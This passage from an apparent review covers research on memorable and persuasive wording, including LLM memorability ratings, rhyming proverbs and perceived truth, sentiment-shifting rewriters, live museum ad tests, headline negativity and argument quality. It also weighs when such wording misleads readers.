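A rewriting system could produce twenty versions of a slogan in seconds, and it would be useful if a language model could pick the most memorable. In *To Words and Beyond*, published in March 2026, Clark and colleagues tested this on the same sentences with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemma-3-27b and Alibaba's Qwen3-32b. They also tried Meta's Llama-3.1-8b but left it out of the results because it sometimes wrote code instead of a rating.

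The researchers told each model that it was an expert in the psychology of language, explained what a memorable sentence was, and asked it to rate memorability from 0 to 1. The ratings were essentially uncorrelated with people's measured memory. Adding three correctly scored examples to the prompt did not help.

They then fine-tuned the models on 625 sentences with their measured scores, and tested them on the remaining three-quarters of the collection. The fine-tuned models explained 45% to 49% of the variance in memorability between sentences, compared with 32% for a simple formula based on distinctiveness of meaning, word memorability and word frequency.

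That result is better than it may look, because the scores partly reflect chance. In the original experiment, scores from one half of the participants correlated 0.56 with scores from the other half. A standard formula, 2*r*/(1 + *r*), gives a reliability of about 0.72 for the combined scores, so even a perfect predictor could explain only about 72% of the variance. The fine-tuned models explained roughly two-thirds of that amount.

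The failure without fine-tuning is specific to memory. When asked how long readers would look at each word in a news article, the models gave estimates that explained about 27% of the variance in eye-tracking data. Clark and colleagues suggest that reading time depends on fairly obvious things, such as a word's length and frequency, whereas the causes of memorability are harder to see. A model trained on human writing may also have picked up people's poor intuitions about memorability.

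All of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Much stronger models exist and may do better, but a developer would need to check their ratings against measurements of what people remember before relying on them.

A fine-tuned judge's score is still only a proxy for memorability, so a system that generates hundreds of slogans and keeps the one with the highest score will tend to pick lines that the judge overrates. The judge's input also includes only the new sentence, so the score cannot reflect whether that sentence makes the same claim as the source text.

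### Quotable, likable and recognisable lines

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues note that scholars usually expect a memorable quote to be both easy to recognise and worth repeating. Both kinds of evidence indicate that uncommon words help, but they conflict on general wording. "We want to make it better" is in the present tense, mentions no person or place and would suit almost any organisation. Those features made film lines portable, yet this sentence was among the hardest to recognise. Conversely, few people will ever have reason to quote the sentence about olive oil.

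Experiments with slogans show the same conflict more directly. In *Intel Inside* (Hodges, Estes and Warren, 2023), 594 students each rated 50 real slogans from a set of 820, then took a surprise recognition test that mixed those slogans with 50 new ones. How much students liked a slogan was unrelated to how well they recognised it (correlation −0.02). They were better at recognising slogans that were longer, contained rare or concrete words, or named the brand. The average slogan had fewer than six words, so the effect of length does not support writing long-winded text.

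Hodges and colleagues then rewrote 25 slogans and showed 243 other students either the original or the new version of each. The students rated how much they liked each slogan on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Change | Liking, before and after | Recognition, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Plainer or shorter wording | 3.22 and 4.48 | 89% and 85% |
| Rarer and more concrete wording | 4.14 and 3.74 | 62% and 81% |
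| Brand name removed | 2.85 and 3.28 | 89% and 62% |
| Brand name added | 3.40 and 2.84 | 65% and 92% |

Every change that improved one measure made the other worse. Hodges and colleagues attribute this to ease of reading, because an easy line is pleasant but a harder one makes readers pay attention. For example, they changed Toyota's "Get the feeling" to "Snag the sensation", which is clumsier but stands out.

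For a rewriting system, the slogan study is stronger evidence than the film study because the researchers changed the wording and measured the effect. But for the first two kinds of change, they picked slogans that had scored badly on the quality they wanted to raise, so almost any new version might have been an improvement. They also say the new versions keep the original meaning, but they changed Club Med's "The antidote for civilization", which offers a holiday from modern life, to "The cure for mankind", which sounds more like a threat.

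Advertisers therefore have to decide what they mean by "memorable" before choosing how to measure it. Quotability matters if they want people to repeat a line to their friends, and recognition memory if they want shoppers to recognise a product next week. However, these recognition tests came only minutes after people had read the slogans.

### What general wording leaves out

The choice also affects accuracy. General wording travels well because it does not depend on a particular situation, but the details that tie a sentence to a situation are often what allow someone to check it. Take the lamp trial again, in which people fell asleep 9 minutes sooner on average. A rewriter that followed the film findings would first put the result in the present tense:

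> The lamp shortens the time taken to fall asleep.

The trial, the number and the words "on average" no longer fit comfortably, so they go. Replacing "the lamp" with something more portable, and adding a rhyme, might give:

> A little light brings an early night.

People could quote this line in unrelated settings, such as on a birthday card. A reader could have checked the original sentence by asking for the trial results, but no trial could show that the new line is false, because it does not specify which light, how early or for whom.

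The film study did not count names, dates or conditions, so this is an inference from its findings on pronouns, articles and tenses. There is better evidence that language models drop such details when they shorten a text. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compares 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy, and the paper puts the rate at 26% to 73% for three of them. The prompts did not ask for catchy summaries, and a request for a quotable line gives a rewriter another reason to leave out the limits on a claim.

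Aiming for recognition memory creates less of this pressure, since concrete words and names help people recognise a line. "Asleep nine minutes sooner, but one in ten got headaches" is more distinctive than a line about early nights, and it keeps the number and the side effect, although it omits the trial and the average. The danger is that writers will invent details, because the easiest way to give a dull sentence a distinctive meaning is to add something unexpected, whether or not it is true.

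## Rhyming proverbs: wording mistaken for truth

Unlike inventing a detail, rhyming a claim can make readers more inclined to believe it without changing its meaning.

To test this, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999, *The Keats heuristic*) took 50 rhyming sayings about human behaviour from two dictionaries and replaced one rhyming word in each with a synonym that did not rhyme. "Woes unite foes" became "Misfortunes unite foes" in one version and "Woes unite enemies" in another. They kept the 30 sayings that none of 20 students remembered and whose versions all 20 thought meant the same.

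Sixty other students then each rated 30 proverbs, ten rhyming and twenty altered, and saw only one version of any proverb. They judged how easy each proverb was to understand and how accurately it described human behaviour, both on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Average rating | Rhyming original | First rhyming word replaced | Second rhyming word replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.38 | 5.15 | 5.33 |
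| Ease of understanding | 7.06 | 6.83 | 7.11 |

The rhyming versions scored over a point higher for perceived accuracy, while the differences in ease of understanding were small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers then asked whether rhyming sayings describe human behaviour more accurately than non-rhyming ones, all 60 students said no, and many looked puzzled.

The gap is about a seventh of the scale's range. SciTechDaily's *The Rhyme-as-Reason Effect* (2022) reports it as 22%, but a percentage means little on a scale that starts at 1.

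The rhyming version was always the original and the other two versions were the researchers' alterations, so the versions differed in polish as well as rhyme. "Great spenders are bad loaners" and "Fear encourages sharp listening", for example, are clumsy. Some substitutions arguably changed the meaning too, since "Variety prevents satiety" is about having had enough and "Variety prevents complacency" is about becoming smug.

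The result is also less certain to extend to other proverbs than to other students. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh tested both and reported both as statistically significant, with *p* < 0.05 for the test across proverbs. But the value they give for that test, *F*(1, 58) = 3.91, corresponds to a *p* of about 0.053, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

### Warning people about the rhyme

In *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), McGlone and Tofighbakhsh cautioned some participants to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its meaning. Rhyming sayings again seemed more accurate than altered ones, but the warning reduced their advantage. According to Colby College's *Finding Reason in Rhyme, Nearly Every Time*, warned participants rated the rhyming sayings markedly lower than the control group did.

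SciTechDaily concludes that the bias is "quite easy to neutralize", which is too hopeful. The warning only reduced rhyme's advantage, and it came from researchers who had nothing to sell. Advertisers have no reason to print such a warning beside a slogan.

### Ease, pleasure or familiarity

McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) proposed that rhyme makes a statement easier to process, and that people mistake this ease for a conviction that the statement is true. Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, reviews evidence that people readily notice whether something feels easy but not why. For example, people expected an exercise routine to be more demanding when its instructions were in a hard-to-read font. The same feeling can influence several judgements. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rhythm is more than just an aesthetic experience*, examine whether rhyme affects how well people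 expect to remember what they study.

Another explanation is that people find a rhyme beautiful and treat beauty as a sign of truth. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh called this the Keats heuristic, after the poet's line "beauty is truth, truth beauty". Rhyme can please people without helping them understand anything. *Language play facilitates language learning* describes an experiment in which listeners rated their feelings as more positive after rhyming poems than after unrhymed ones, especially when the poems were made up of invented words.

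A third possible explanation is familiarity. The American Scholar's *If It Talks Like the Truth* suggests that people may trust an old saying because they assume it has survived for a reason. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh used unfamiliar proverbs to rule this out, but a new saying can still feel familiar. Schwarz notes that people wrongly "recognise" new things that are easy to process. Rhyme also makes a sentence sound like a proverb, which may be enough for some readers to assume it contains folk wisdom.

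The warning experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because people could discount ease, beauty or a proverbial sound once someone had pointed it out. Experiments that measure ease and beauty separately are more useful.

Menninghaus, Bohrn and colleagues (2015), in *Rhetorical features facilitate prosodic processing while handicapping ease of semantic comprehension*, compared versions of 30 unfamiliar German proverbs with and without rhyme, and with and without the original's regular beat and terse wording. They illustrate the method in English with "East or West, home is best". Removing the rhyme gives "North or South, home is best", and removing the beat and brevity gives "Whether it's in the East or West, being at home is best".

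Readers found the versions with neither feature easiest to understand, but found the rhyming versions more beautiful. This counts against the idea that rhyme works by making the meaning easier to grasp. Rhyme may still make the sound of a sentence easier to process. Menninghaus and colleagues interpret their results this way, but they did not measure it directly.

They also asked 20 people which version they would use to persuade someone. For every 100 times people chose the plain version, they chose the full original about 190 times, the version with only rhyme 63 times and the version with only beat and brevity 28 times. But these were guesses about what would work, and a pilot study that asked readers how persuasive they found the sentences gave no clear result.

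An eye-tracking experiment partly supports the ease explanation. In *Rhyme as reason*, Blohm, Dera and Willems (2023) had 54 people read 48 Dutch couplets, either as written or with one rhyming word replaced. Readers found the rhyming couplets more meaningful, but rhyme did not reliably speed up reading overall. However, rhyme's effect on the time people spent on the rhyming words predicted about 11% of the variation in its effect on meaningfulness. This is indirect evidence about belief, because a couplet can seem meaningful without seeming true.

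Ease of processing can also raise belief without rhyme. Newman, Sanson and colleagues (2014), in *People with Easier to Pronounce Names Promote Truthiness of Claims*, found that people were more likely to accept a claim when it came from someone whose name was easy to pronounce. But people also judged those names more favourably, so pleasure could be part of the cause here too. Ease and pleasure may be impossible to separate completely because, according to Schwarz, easy processing is itself pleasant.

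### Reversed phrases and weaker results

Later work found much smaller effects for another figure of speech, phrases that repeat words in reverse order, such as "all for one, one for all". *Beauty and truth, truth and beauty* (Kara-Yakoubian, Walker and colleagues, 2020; full paper 2022) compared these phrases with reworded versions. For example, the researchers changed "It's nice to be important, but it's more important to be nice" to "It's nice to be important, but it's more critical to be kind" (Kara-Yakoubian, 2022, *Expressions such as "all for one, one for all" are perceived as more accurate*). The first study used a 9-point scale, and later studies used 7 points.

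| Study | Participants | Pairs of statements | Accuracy, reversed phrase | Accuracy, paraphrase | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 18 | 6.28 | 6.08 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 206 | 25 | 5.04 | 5.00 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 205 | 30 | 4.76 | 4.69 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 186 | 37 | 4.85 | 4.71 | 0.14 |

All the gaps except the second study's were statistically significant, but each was less than a tenth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely ratings vary. Most participants denied that poetic language is more accurate, as McGlone and Tofighbakhsh's students had.

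In the fourth study, people responded about 10% faster to the reversed phrases, and their speed partly accounted for the higher ratings. Kara-Yakoubian and colleagues treat response time as a measure of ease, but people may also respond quickly because they already agree with a statement, in which case belief would explain the speed.

Laboratory comparisons may also overstate the effect of rhyme in a single slogan. Schwarz points out that ease of processing has more influence when it varies from one item to the next. The students in McGlone and Tofighbakhsh's study saw rhyming and unrhymed proverbs in the same list, whereas a shopper usually sees only one version of a slogan.

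The results for slogans are mixed. Filkukova and Klempe (2013), in *Rhyme As Reason in Commercial and Social Advertising*, compared rhyming and unrhymed slogans. According to SciTechDaily, people found the rhyming ones more likable, trustworthy and persuasive, but the advantage was weaker for social causes, such as human rights, than for products. This is probably because people already hold opinions about social causes. Rhyme made no significant difference to the slogans' credibility when the questions concerned their content. Rhyme may therefore improve people's opinion of an advertisement more than it changes their minds about its claims.

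### Repetition

The evidence that repetition raises belief is much stronger. In a typical experiment, people read a series of true and false statements, and later judge the truth of some of them mixed with new ones. On average, they rate the repeated statements as truer. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* cites a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many others) that put the difference at about half a standard deviation. That is at least five times the gap for reversed phrases, although the comparison is rough because the experiments differ.

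Repetition also makes false statements seem truer. The first experiment to show this, by Hasher and colleagues, included the false statement "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". *That's just like, your opinion, man* reports that the effect can appear even when people know that the information is wrong. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* reports that researchers have found it with product claims and health information, among other materials.

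The quotable film lines and slogans in earlier studies rhymed more often than the texts they were compared with. If a rhyme gets people to repeat a claim, the repetition could raise belief in it among people who hear it several times. For a rewriter, this indirect effect may matter more than the direct effect of rhyme. It is inferred from separate findings, though, and would apply just as much to a catchy line that does not rhyme.

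### Can style alone mislead?

Changing "Woes unite enemies" to "Woes unite foes" keeps the same claim and adds no evidence, but readers may believe the rhyming version more. A check that the rewrite preserves meaning would rightly pass this change.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes it possible to say when a rhyme should count as evidence:

odds after hearing the rhyme = odds before × P(rhyme | claim is true) / P(rhyme | claim is false).

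The fraction compares how likely a rhyme is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. If a system can rhyme true and false claims equally well, the fraction is 1, and a rhyme should not change the odds that the claim is true. Ease of processing can be a reasonable guide to truth because, as Schwarz notes, familiar and consistent information tends to be easier to process. But it becomes a worse guide when a program can make any claim read smoothly.

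It is harder to tell whether using a rhyme in this way is dishonest. The saying "Liquor before beer, you're in the clear" is false, because drinking too much can make people ill whatever order they drink in. But an invented rhyme on the same subject, "Too much beer or too much wine, either way you won't feel fine", is true.

One defence of rhyme is that every sentence has some style, and readers may believe a clumsy one less than they should. A health writer who uses the true rhyme makes no doubtful claim and may help people remember the warning. Someone who uses the liquor rhyme knowing it is false is being dishonest, but would be equally dishonest in prose. On this view, the problem is the false claim, and the rhyme only makes it more effective.

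The first argument against using rhyme to persuade is that it may influence people in a way they would reject. The students all denied that rhyme was a sign of accuracy, yet it may have changed their ratings. Rhyme would also work as well for the false claim about liquor as for the true one, so readers who respond to it have no protection against the false claim. Its influence may also depend on readers not noticing it. Menninghaus and colleagues mention that many classical treatises on rhetoric advised speakers to hide their effort, because listeners who noticed it might suspect manipulation.

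The defence is convincing when the evidence for a claim is overwhelming. Nobody is misled by becoming more certain that heavy drinking makes people ill. The defence is weaker when the evidence is limited, as with the lamp and its single six-week trial. A rhyme that left buyers certain of the result would mislead them about the strength of the evidence, even if every word were accurate, and a writer who knowingly relied on that effect would be dishonest.

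McGlone and Tofighbakhsh cite the defence lawyer Johnnie Cochran, who told the jury at O. J. Simpson's murder trial that if the gloves didn't fit, "you must acquit". They object that the jury had to consider all the evidence, not just the gloves. Nobody tested the jurors with an unrhymed version, so the rhyme's effect on the verdict is unknown. But it is easier to ask why when the line doesn't rhyme, as in "If the gloves are too small, you have to find him not guilty".

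SciTechDaily recommends restating a rhyme in this way before deciding whether to believe it. The developer of a rewriting system could also show the rhyme to one group of readers and a plain version to another, then ask both groups how certain they are of the claim. If the rhyme makes readers more certain than the evidence justifies, the system should use the plain version or state the limits of the evidence beside the rhyme.

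## Museum advertisements: milder and stronger positive wording

A rhyme can make a claim more convincing without changing it, but an adjective adds to the claim, even if it adds only an opinion. PersuAIDE added adjectives such as "dazzling" to product descriptions, but nobody tested whether shoppers liked them. Researchers in Trento, Italy, had already tested emotive adjectives on the public in 2012, using real advertisements for medieval frescoes.

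### How Valentino changes a sentence

The advertisements grew out of work on a mobile museum guide. Marco Guerini, Carlo Strapparava and Oliviero Stock wanted the guide to reword its commentary to draw visitors towards particular paintings. In 2008 they presented Valentino, a program that makes a text more positive or more negative, and described it again in 2011.

The user gives Valentino a short sentence and a target between −1, for very negative, and 1, for very positive. The program has lists of related words, with a sentiment score for each word from SentiWordNet, a database that rates the word senses in WordNet. Whitehead and Cavedon (2010), in *Generating Shifting Sentiment for a Conversational Agent*, reproduce part of one list, in which "hunk" scores 0.375, "man" scores 0, and "dude" and "beau" each score −0.125. A sentence's score is the sum of the scores of its words:

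valence = *v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ.

Replacing "man" with "hunk" therefore adds 0.375. Valentino works through the sentence until the total meets the target, and it can make three kinds of change:

- replace a word that has only one meaning with its dictionary definition;
- swap a word for a more positive or more negative one from the same list;
- add, remove or replace an adverb beside a verb.

In an example from *Valence Shifting* (Gardiner and Dras, 2012), Valentino successfully changed "We ate a very good dish" to "We ate an incredibly delicious dish" and, in the other direction, to "We ate a good dish". It did worse with a sentence in which Bob admits that John is "absolutely the best guy". With the target at 1, John became "a superb hunk", and at −1 he became "an acceptable eunuch", which changes the tone but also makes a claim about his body.

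Adding up fixed scores also ignores how words affect each other. Whitehead and Cavedon point out that "long term" makes an illness sound worse and a vacation sound better.

Valentino's creators did not report an evaluation, so Whitehead and Cavedon built and tested a simpler version. It replaced one word at a time, and accepted a new word only if that word also appeared beside the same neighbouring words in a huge collection of web text. It accepted 210 swaps across 25 sentences, and Whitehead judged 155 of them unacceptable. About half of the unacceptable swaps changed the meaning, for example by replacing "winner" with "walloper".

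The researchers then picked 100 of the most natural rewrites and asked six people whether each was more positive or more negative than the original. The six agreed with one another to some extent, but their answers did not reliably correlate with the program's positivity scores.

The problem was mainly the choice of words. Gardiner and Dras picked 20 pairs of words by hand and put them into sentences from film reviews. Forty people rated how negative the sentences were on a scale from 0 to 10, giving the harsher versions an average of 6.11 and the softer ones 4.82. The harsher version scored higher in every pair, so one well-chosen word is enough to change how negative a sentence seems.

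Some of those pairs also changed the facts. Replacing "scandal" with "event" lowered negativity by 3.1 points, more than any other swap, and removed the information that somebody had behaved badly. Replacing "assassination" with "death" lowered negativity by only 0.2 points, but removed the information that somebody had been murdered. The size of a change in sentiment therefore doesn't reliably show how much meaning was lost.

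### Two tests with live advertisements

Guerini, Strapparava and Stock (2012), in *Ecological Evaluation of Persuasive Messages Using Google AdWords*, advertised the Eagle Tower in Trento, which contains eleven frescoes known as the cycle of the months. They paid Google to show two versions of an advertisement in rotation, then compared their click-through rates (clicks divided by displays). This method has an advantage over asking paid volunteers which text they find persuasive, because the people who saw the advertisements did not know they were in an experiment and earned nothing for clicking.

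To write the advertisements, the researchers looked up which adjectives most often accompany each noun on the web, rather than using Valentino. Three people helped to rank the candidates by emotional strength. The milder version mentioned a "gentle knight" and an "African lion", and the stronger one a "valorous knight" and an "indomitable lion".

The first test ran for 48 hours and cost 30 euros. The table gives clicks out of displays. For the separate searches, the clicks are calculated from the percentages reported in the paper.

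| Search that triggered the advertisement | Milder wording | Stronger wording |
|---|---|---|
| "medieval art" | 5 of 657 | 1 of 701 |
| medieval times history | 4 of 239 | 2 of 233 |
| pictures middle ages | 15 of 1,114 | 12 of 1,215 |
| All displays, including those on other websites | 31 of 18,463 | 20 of 19,619 |

The milder version did better overall, but the difference was not statistically significant. A standard test gives a *p* of about 0.08, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time.

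Guerini and colleagues then split the results by search term and reported a significant advantage for milder wording among people who had searched for "medieval art". They suggest that these people cared more about the subject and so reacted to finer differences in wording. That explanation is plausible, but the finding rests on only six clicks, five for the milder version and one for the stronger. The two versions were displayed nearly the same number of times, so if wording made no difference, each click would be much like a coin toss. Six coin tosses split at least as unevenly as five to one about 22% of the time. The paper gives a significance level below 1%, which is hard to reconcile with so few clicks.

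Examining several search terms also makes a striking result more likely to appear by chance. A proper test of the idea about keen searchers would have needed a new experiment, with "medieval art" chosen in advance.

For the second test, which cost 17.50 euros, the researchers moved the knight into the advertisement's title and dropped the lion from the comparison. This time they split the results by where the advertisement appeared.

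| Position | "Gentle knight" | "Valorous knight" |
|---|---|---|
| Google search, top | 5 of 77 | 2 of 68 |
| Google search, elsewhere on the page | 0 of 219 | 1 of 277 |
| Partner search sites, top | 2 of 55 | 4 of 65 |
| Partner search sites, elsewhere on the page | 3 of 96 | 1 of 105 |
| All displays | 10 of 462 | 8 of 524 |

The overall difference was again not significant. The authors highlighted the fourth row, where the milder wording got three clicks and the stronger wording got one. They proposed that milder wording works better on attentive users, since only they would notice an advertisement in a less prominent place. But if each click were equally likely to go to either wording, four clicks would split at least that unevenly 10 times in 16. The stronger wording also got more clicks in two of the four positions.

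Neither test included a neutral version, such as "a knight and a lion", so the results cannot show whether either adjective was better than none. The researchers assumed, based on earlier work, that emotive wording works better than neutral wording.

The adjectives differ in meaning and familiarity as well as strength. "African" describes where a lion comes from and is hardly praise. "Valorous" is a rarer word than "gentle", and a gentle knight is a different character from a valorous one. If more people did prefer the first advertisement, they may have liked its plainer vocabulary.

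The researchers presented these as pilot experiments, meant mainly to show that the method was fast and cheap. However, one feature they recommend would make false findings more likely. Google's tool checked for significance continuously, so an experimenter could stop as soon as a difference appeared. Chance differences come and go as data accumulate, so an experimenter who stops at the first one will often mistake chance for a real effect.

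Their website also had links for opening times and for booking a visit. Use of those links would have been a better sign of persuasion than a click, but they report only click rates.

### What larger studies found about clicks

In *Algorithmic Copywriting* (2021), Youngmann, Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues at Microsoft used far more data, collecting over 114,000 health advertisements and training a program to rewrite them. Each training example paired two advertisements that had appeared for the same search, and the program learned to turn the less clicked one into the more clicked one. In a live test of twenty advertisements in 2020, the rewritten versions drew 32% more clicks on average than the human-written originals. The researchers had picked advertisements for which a ranking program ranked the generated text higher, so the average gain across all advertisements may be smaller.

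Programs trained on people's ratings scored the rewrites as more positive and more exciting than the originals. The rewrites also contained more calls to action, such as "discover" or "read more", so the test does not show how much of the gain came from sentiment.

Click rates for the human-written advertisements rose with the strength of sentiment, whether positive or negative (correlation 0.62), which seems to contradict the museum researchers' preference for mild wording. Most of the sentiment scores were positive, so the correlation mainly compares very positive advertisements with mildly positive ones and is weak evidence about negative ones. It also compares different products from different advertisers. Advertisements containing words such as "best" or "top" got 33% more clicks than the average for the same search, but those mentioning a discount or a deal got 49% more, and a discount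 is a reason to click whatever the tone.

The results for news headlines were different. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed experiments by Upworthy, an American website known for clickbait. Upworthy wrote several headlines for the same story, showed them to visitors at random and counted clicks. After filtering, the data covered 12,448 experiments and 53,699 headlines. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

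These are relative changes. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word would raise it to about 1.42%, or three extra clicks in every 10,000 displays. An experiment would need roughly two million displays of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small. The larger museum test had fewer than 20,000 displays of each version.

Negative emotions also differed in their effects. Words associated with sadness raised clicks, words associated with fear lowered them, and words associated with anger had no reliable effect. Words associated with joy also lowered clicks.

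Upworthy randomised whole headlines, not single words, so a headline with a negative word could differ from the others in its test in many other ways. In one experiment, a headline containing "crushed" had a click rate of 1.10% and another containing "troubling" had 0.66%. Each had one negative word, yet the gap between them was far larger than the average effect of adding such a word. The word counts are also crude, since the dictionary counted "kind" in "kind of important" as positive.

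Matias (2024), who helped to publish the Upworthy archive, reported that 22% of its experiments may not have assigned visitors properly at random, probably because a server stored one version of a page and showed it to everyone for a while. When Robertson and colleagues left those experiments out, their results barely changed. *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, a separate analysis of the archive, also found that negative emotion words raised clicks. Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, found that negativity and references to social groups each add to a headline's appeal.

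All three analyses study readers of the same website between 2013 and 2015, so they don't confirm one another as three separate experiments would.

### When praise persuades and when it arouses distrust

People searching for a cough remedy already want one, and "best" offers a quick way to choose. A headline about something going wrong can attract people who are scrolling past the news with no such aim, because it seems to offer information that might matter. This would explain why positive words go with more clicks in searches and fewer in news, although none of these studies tested the explanation directly.

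A click also means different things for news headlines and museum advertisements. A person can click on a sad headline without liking the story or the website, which may suit a publisher that earns money from page views, whereas a museum needs people to like what they read enough to visit.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) measured liking more directly in *First Impressions*, an experiment on product reviews. They took Amazon's AI-written summaries of customer reviews for four products, including a camera and a dog leash, and made a positive and a negative version of each. Both versions covered the same features in the same order, but an autofocus described as "fast" in the positive version was "slow" in the negative one. The researchers asked 278 people how they felt about each product before and after reading a summary.

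Negative summaries had much more effect than positive ones. In the fitted model, when people read the summary straight after the seller's description, negative summaries lowered scores on a five-point scale by about 1.5 points on average, and positive ones raised them by about 0.3. When people had read some customer reviews first, the fall was about 0.6 and the rise about 0.2. Willingness to buy followed the same pattern.

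Part of the reason may be that the seller's description had already made a good impression, leaving less room for improvement. The summaries changed both the tone and what people learned about the product, since a slow autofocus is a defect. The result is therefore better evidence of how people respond to good and bad news about a product than of how they respond to adjectives.

Bayes' rule suggests another reason. Praise should raise a reader's opinion of a product only if good products get praised more often than bad ones. Sellers praise nearly everything, so "superb" in an advertisement carries little information. Criticism is more informative because sellers rarely volunteer a fault and customers have less reason to invent one.

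The same reasoning shows how praise could backfire. Suppose sellers of good products usually have something specific to report, so only 30% of them use "superb", compared with 60% of sellers of poor products (these numbers are invented). Reading "superb" should then halve the odds that a product is good, which lowers a 50% chance to about 33%. On this account, vague praise arouses distrust when readers expect an honest seller to say something more specific.

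That could be why "indomitable lion" did no better than "African lion", but the museum researchers measured only clicks, not trust. Readers can also be suspicious of the writer. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to compare AI-made and human-made advertisements. People preferred the AI-made ones 59.1% of the time, which the researchers attribute partly to more aspirational messages. They also report a penalty of 21.2 percentage points when people correctly recognised an advertisement as AI-made, although the AI-made advertisements were still preferred.

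Language models can also change the sentiment of a text without being asked to. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models, all now old, summarise product reviews and news interviews. The overall sentiment changed in about 22% of the summaries. With product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, the opposite of what an advertiser would want.

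### How an adjective can mislead

Some praise is uncheckable, as "wonderful" was in the lamp advertisement. No measurement could show that a fresco is not "superb".

Other adjectives sound like praise but also make a factual claim. Guerini and colleagues describe the frescoes as a "unique example" of non-religious medieval frescoes in Europe, which a historian could refute by finding a second example. The word "mild" in the lamp advertisement worked the same way. A program that chooses words by sentiment score will treat "superb" and "unique" alike, although only "unique" needs evidence.

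The health advertisements show how easily making a text livelier can introduce such claims. One original was a question about what dark urine means. In the rewrite, dark urine became a sign "to never ignore", with a blank for the number of common causes. When the original had no number to fill a blank, Youngmann and colleagues suggested using the most common number in their data, 10. That number would be a fabrication unless the linked page happened to list ten causes. They intended a person to check the finished advertisements, and that person would need to check facts as well as grammar.

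Search advertisements have a strict length limit, so an adjective can also take the space needed to mention a drawback. Suppose the tower had a long staircase and no lift. "Indomitable" takes up eleven characters and "no lift" only seven. A visitor who uses a wheelchair would much rather read "no lift", and an advertisement that used the adjective instead could mislead that visitor even if everything in it were true.

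US law makes a similar distinction. Under the Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement on deception, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people who are acting reasonably, on a point likely to affect their choices. The Commission generally does not pursue puffery, obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. It also warns that accurate details further down may not correct a false headline, since a reasonable person may read only the headline.

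By this standard, "superb frescoes" is puffery, but "mild headaches" is not, because buyers would believe it and might act on it. Not mentioning that there is no lift could count as deceptive if the rest of the advertisement gave the impression that anyone could visit easily.

The law assumes that people ignore puffery, but if "best" brings in a third more clicks, some people are responding to it. They may still not take the word literally. Clicking takes little effort, and people may try the "best" result first without believing that anyone has compared the alternatives. This explanation is reasonable for frescoes but weaker for "best remedy for cough", since people who are ill may well assume that somebody has tested the remedies. The Commission's statement allows for this by judging an advertisement aimed at a particular group, such as seriously ill people, by its effect on an ordinary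 member of that group.

Recent rewriting systems try to control exaggeration by its style. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) describes a language model guided by two smaller programs, one that penalises clickbait style and one that rewards chosen kinds of appeal. Such a penalty should discourage "You won't believe these frescoes", but it would be less effective against an inaccurate "mild", because the word is calm and ordinary. To catch that error, a system would have to identify each adjective that evidence could prove wrong and check it against the source text.

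## Debate arguments rewritten with more or less emotion

Emotional words are often part of an argument's reasoning, so it is hard to make an argument more or less emotional without also changing its reasoning. Chen and Eger (2025) tried to do this in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* by having OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite political speeches and other arguments.

### What an argument contains

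One of their topics was a UK bill to make abducting a dog or cat a crime in its own right. The following argument for it is invented, but it borrows a comparison from a speech in Parliament:

> Dog theft should be a separate crime. Losing a dog hurts its owner far more than losing a phone, and the law should reflect how much harm a theft does. The owner of a stolen phone can buy another one just like it, even if the phone cost more than a dog.

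The first sentence is the claim. The reason, also called a premise, is that losing a dog hurts more than losing a phone. The principle that the law should take account of harm connects the reason to the claim. Someone who rejected that principle could agree that losing a dog hurts more and still oppose the bill. The last sentence answers the objection that phones are often worth more money.

Writers often leave out some of these parts. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an argument that everyone has a right to life and that executing murderers violates it. Readers have to supply the claim that the death penalty is wrong.

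### Sound arguments and convincing arguments

In formal logic, an argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion has to follow from them. Few everyday arguments meet that standard, because new information can usually overturn them. Wachsmuth and colleagues reviewed other ways of judging arguments and grouped them into three dimensions:

- Logical quality, or cogency: the reasons are worth believing, relevant to the claim, and together sufficient to support it.
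- Rhetorical quality, or effectiveness: the text persuades its intended readers. Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, a suitable style and a sensible order all contribute.
- Dialectical quality, or reasonableness: the text helps to settle the disagreement in a way its readers can accept, which includes answering the objections they are likely to raise.

The argument "My neighbour's dog disappeared last week, so dog theft is out of control" might be effective with a nervous dog owner, but it is not cogent, since one missing dog is not enough to support the claim. Conversely, the argument about the right to life may fail to persuade a reader who is upset about a particular murder, however good its logic. Wachsmuth, in *Assessment of the Quality of Argumentation*, describes cogency and reasonableness as quality in theory, and the effect on people as quality in practice.

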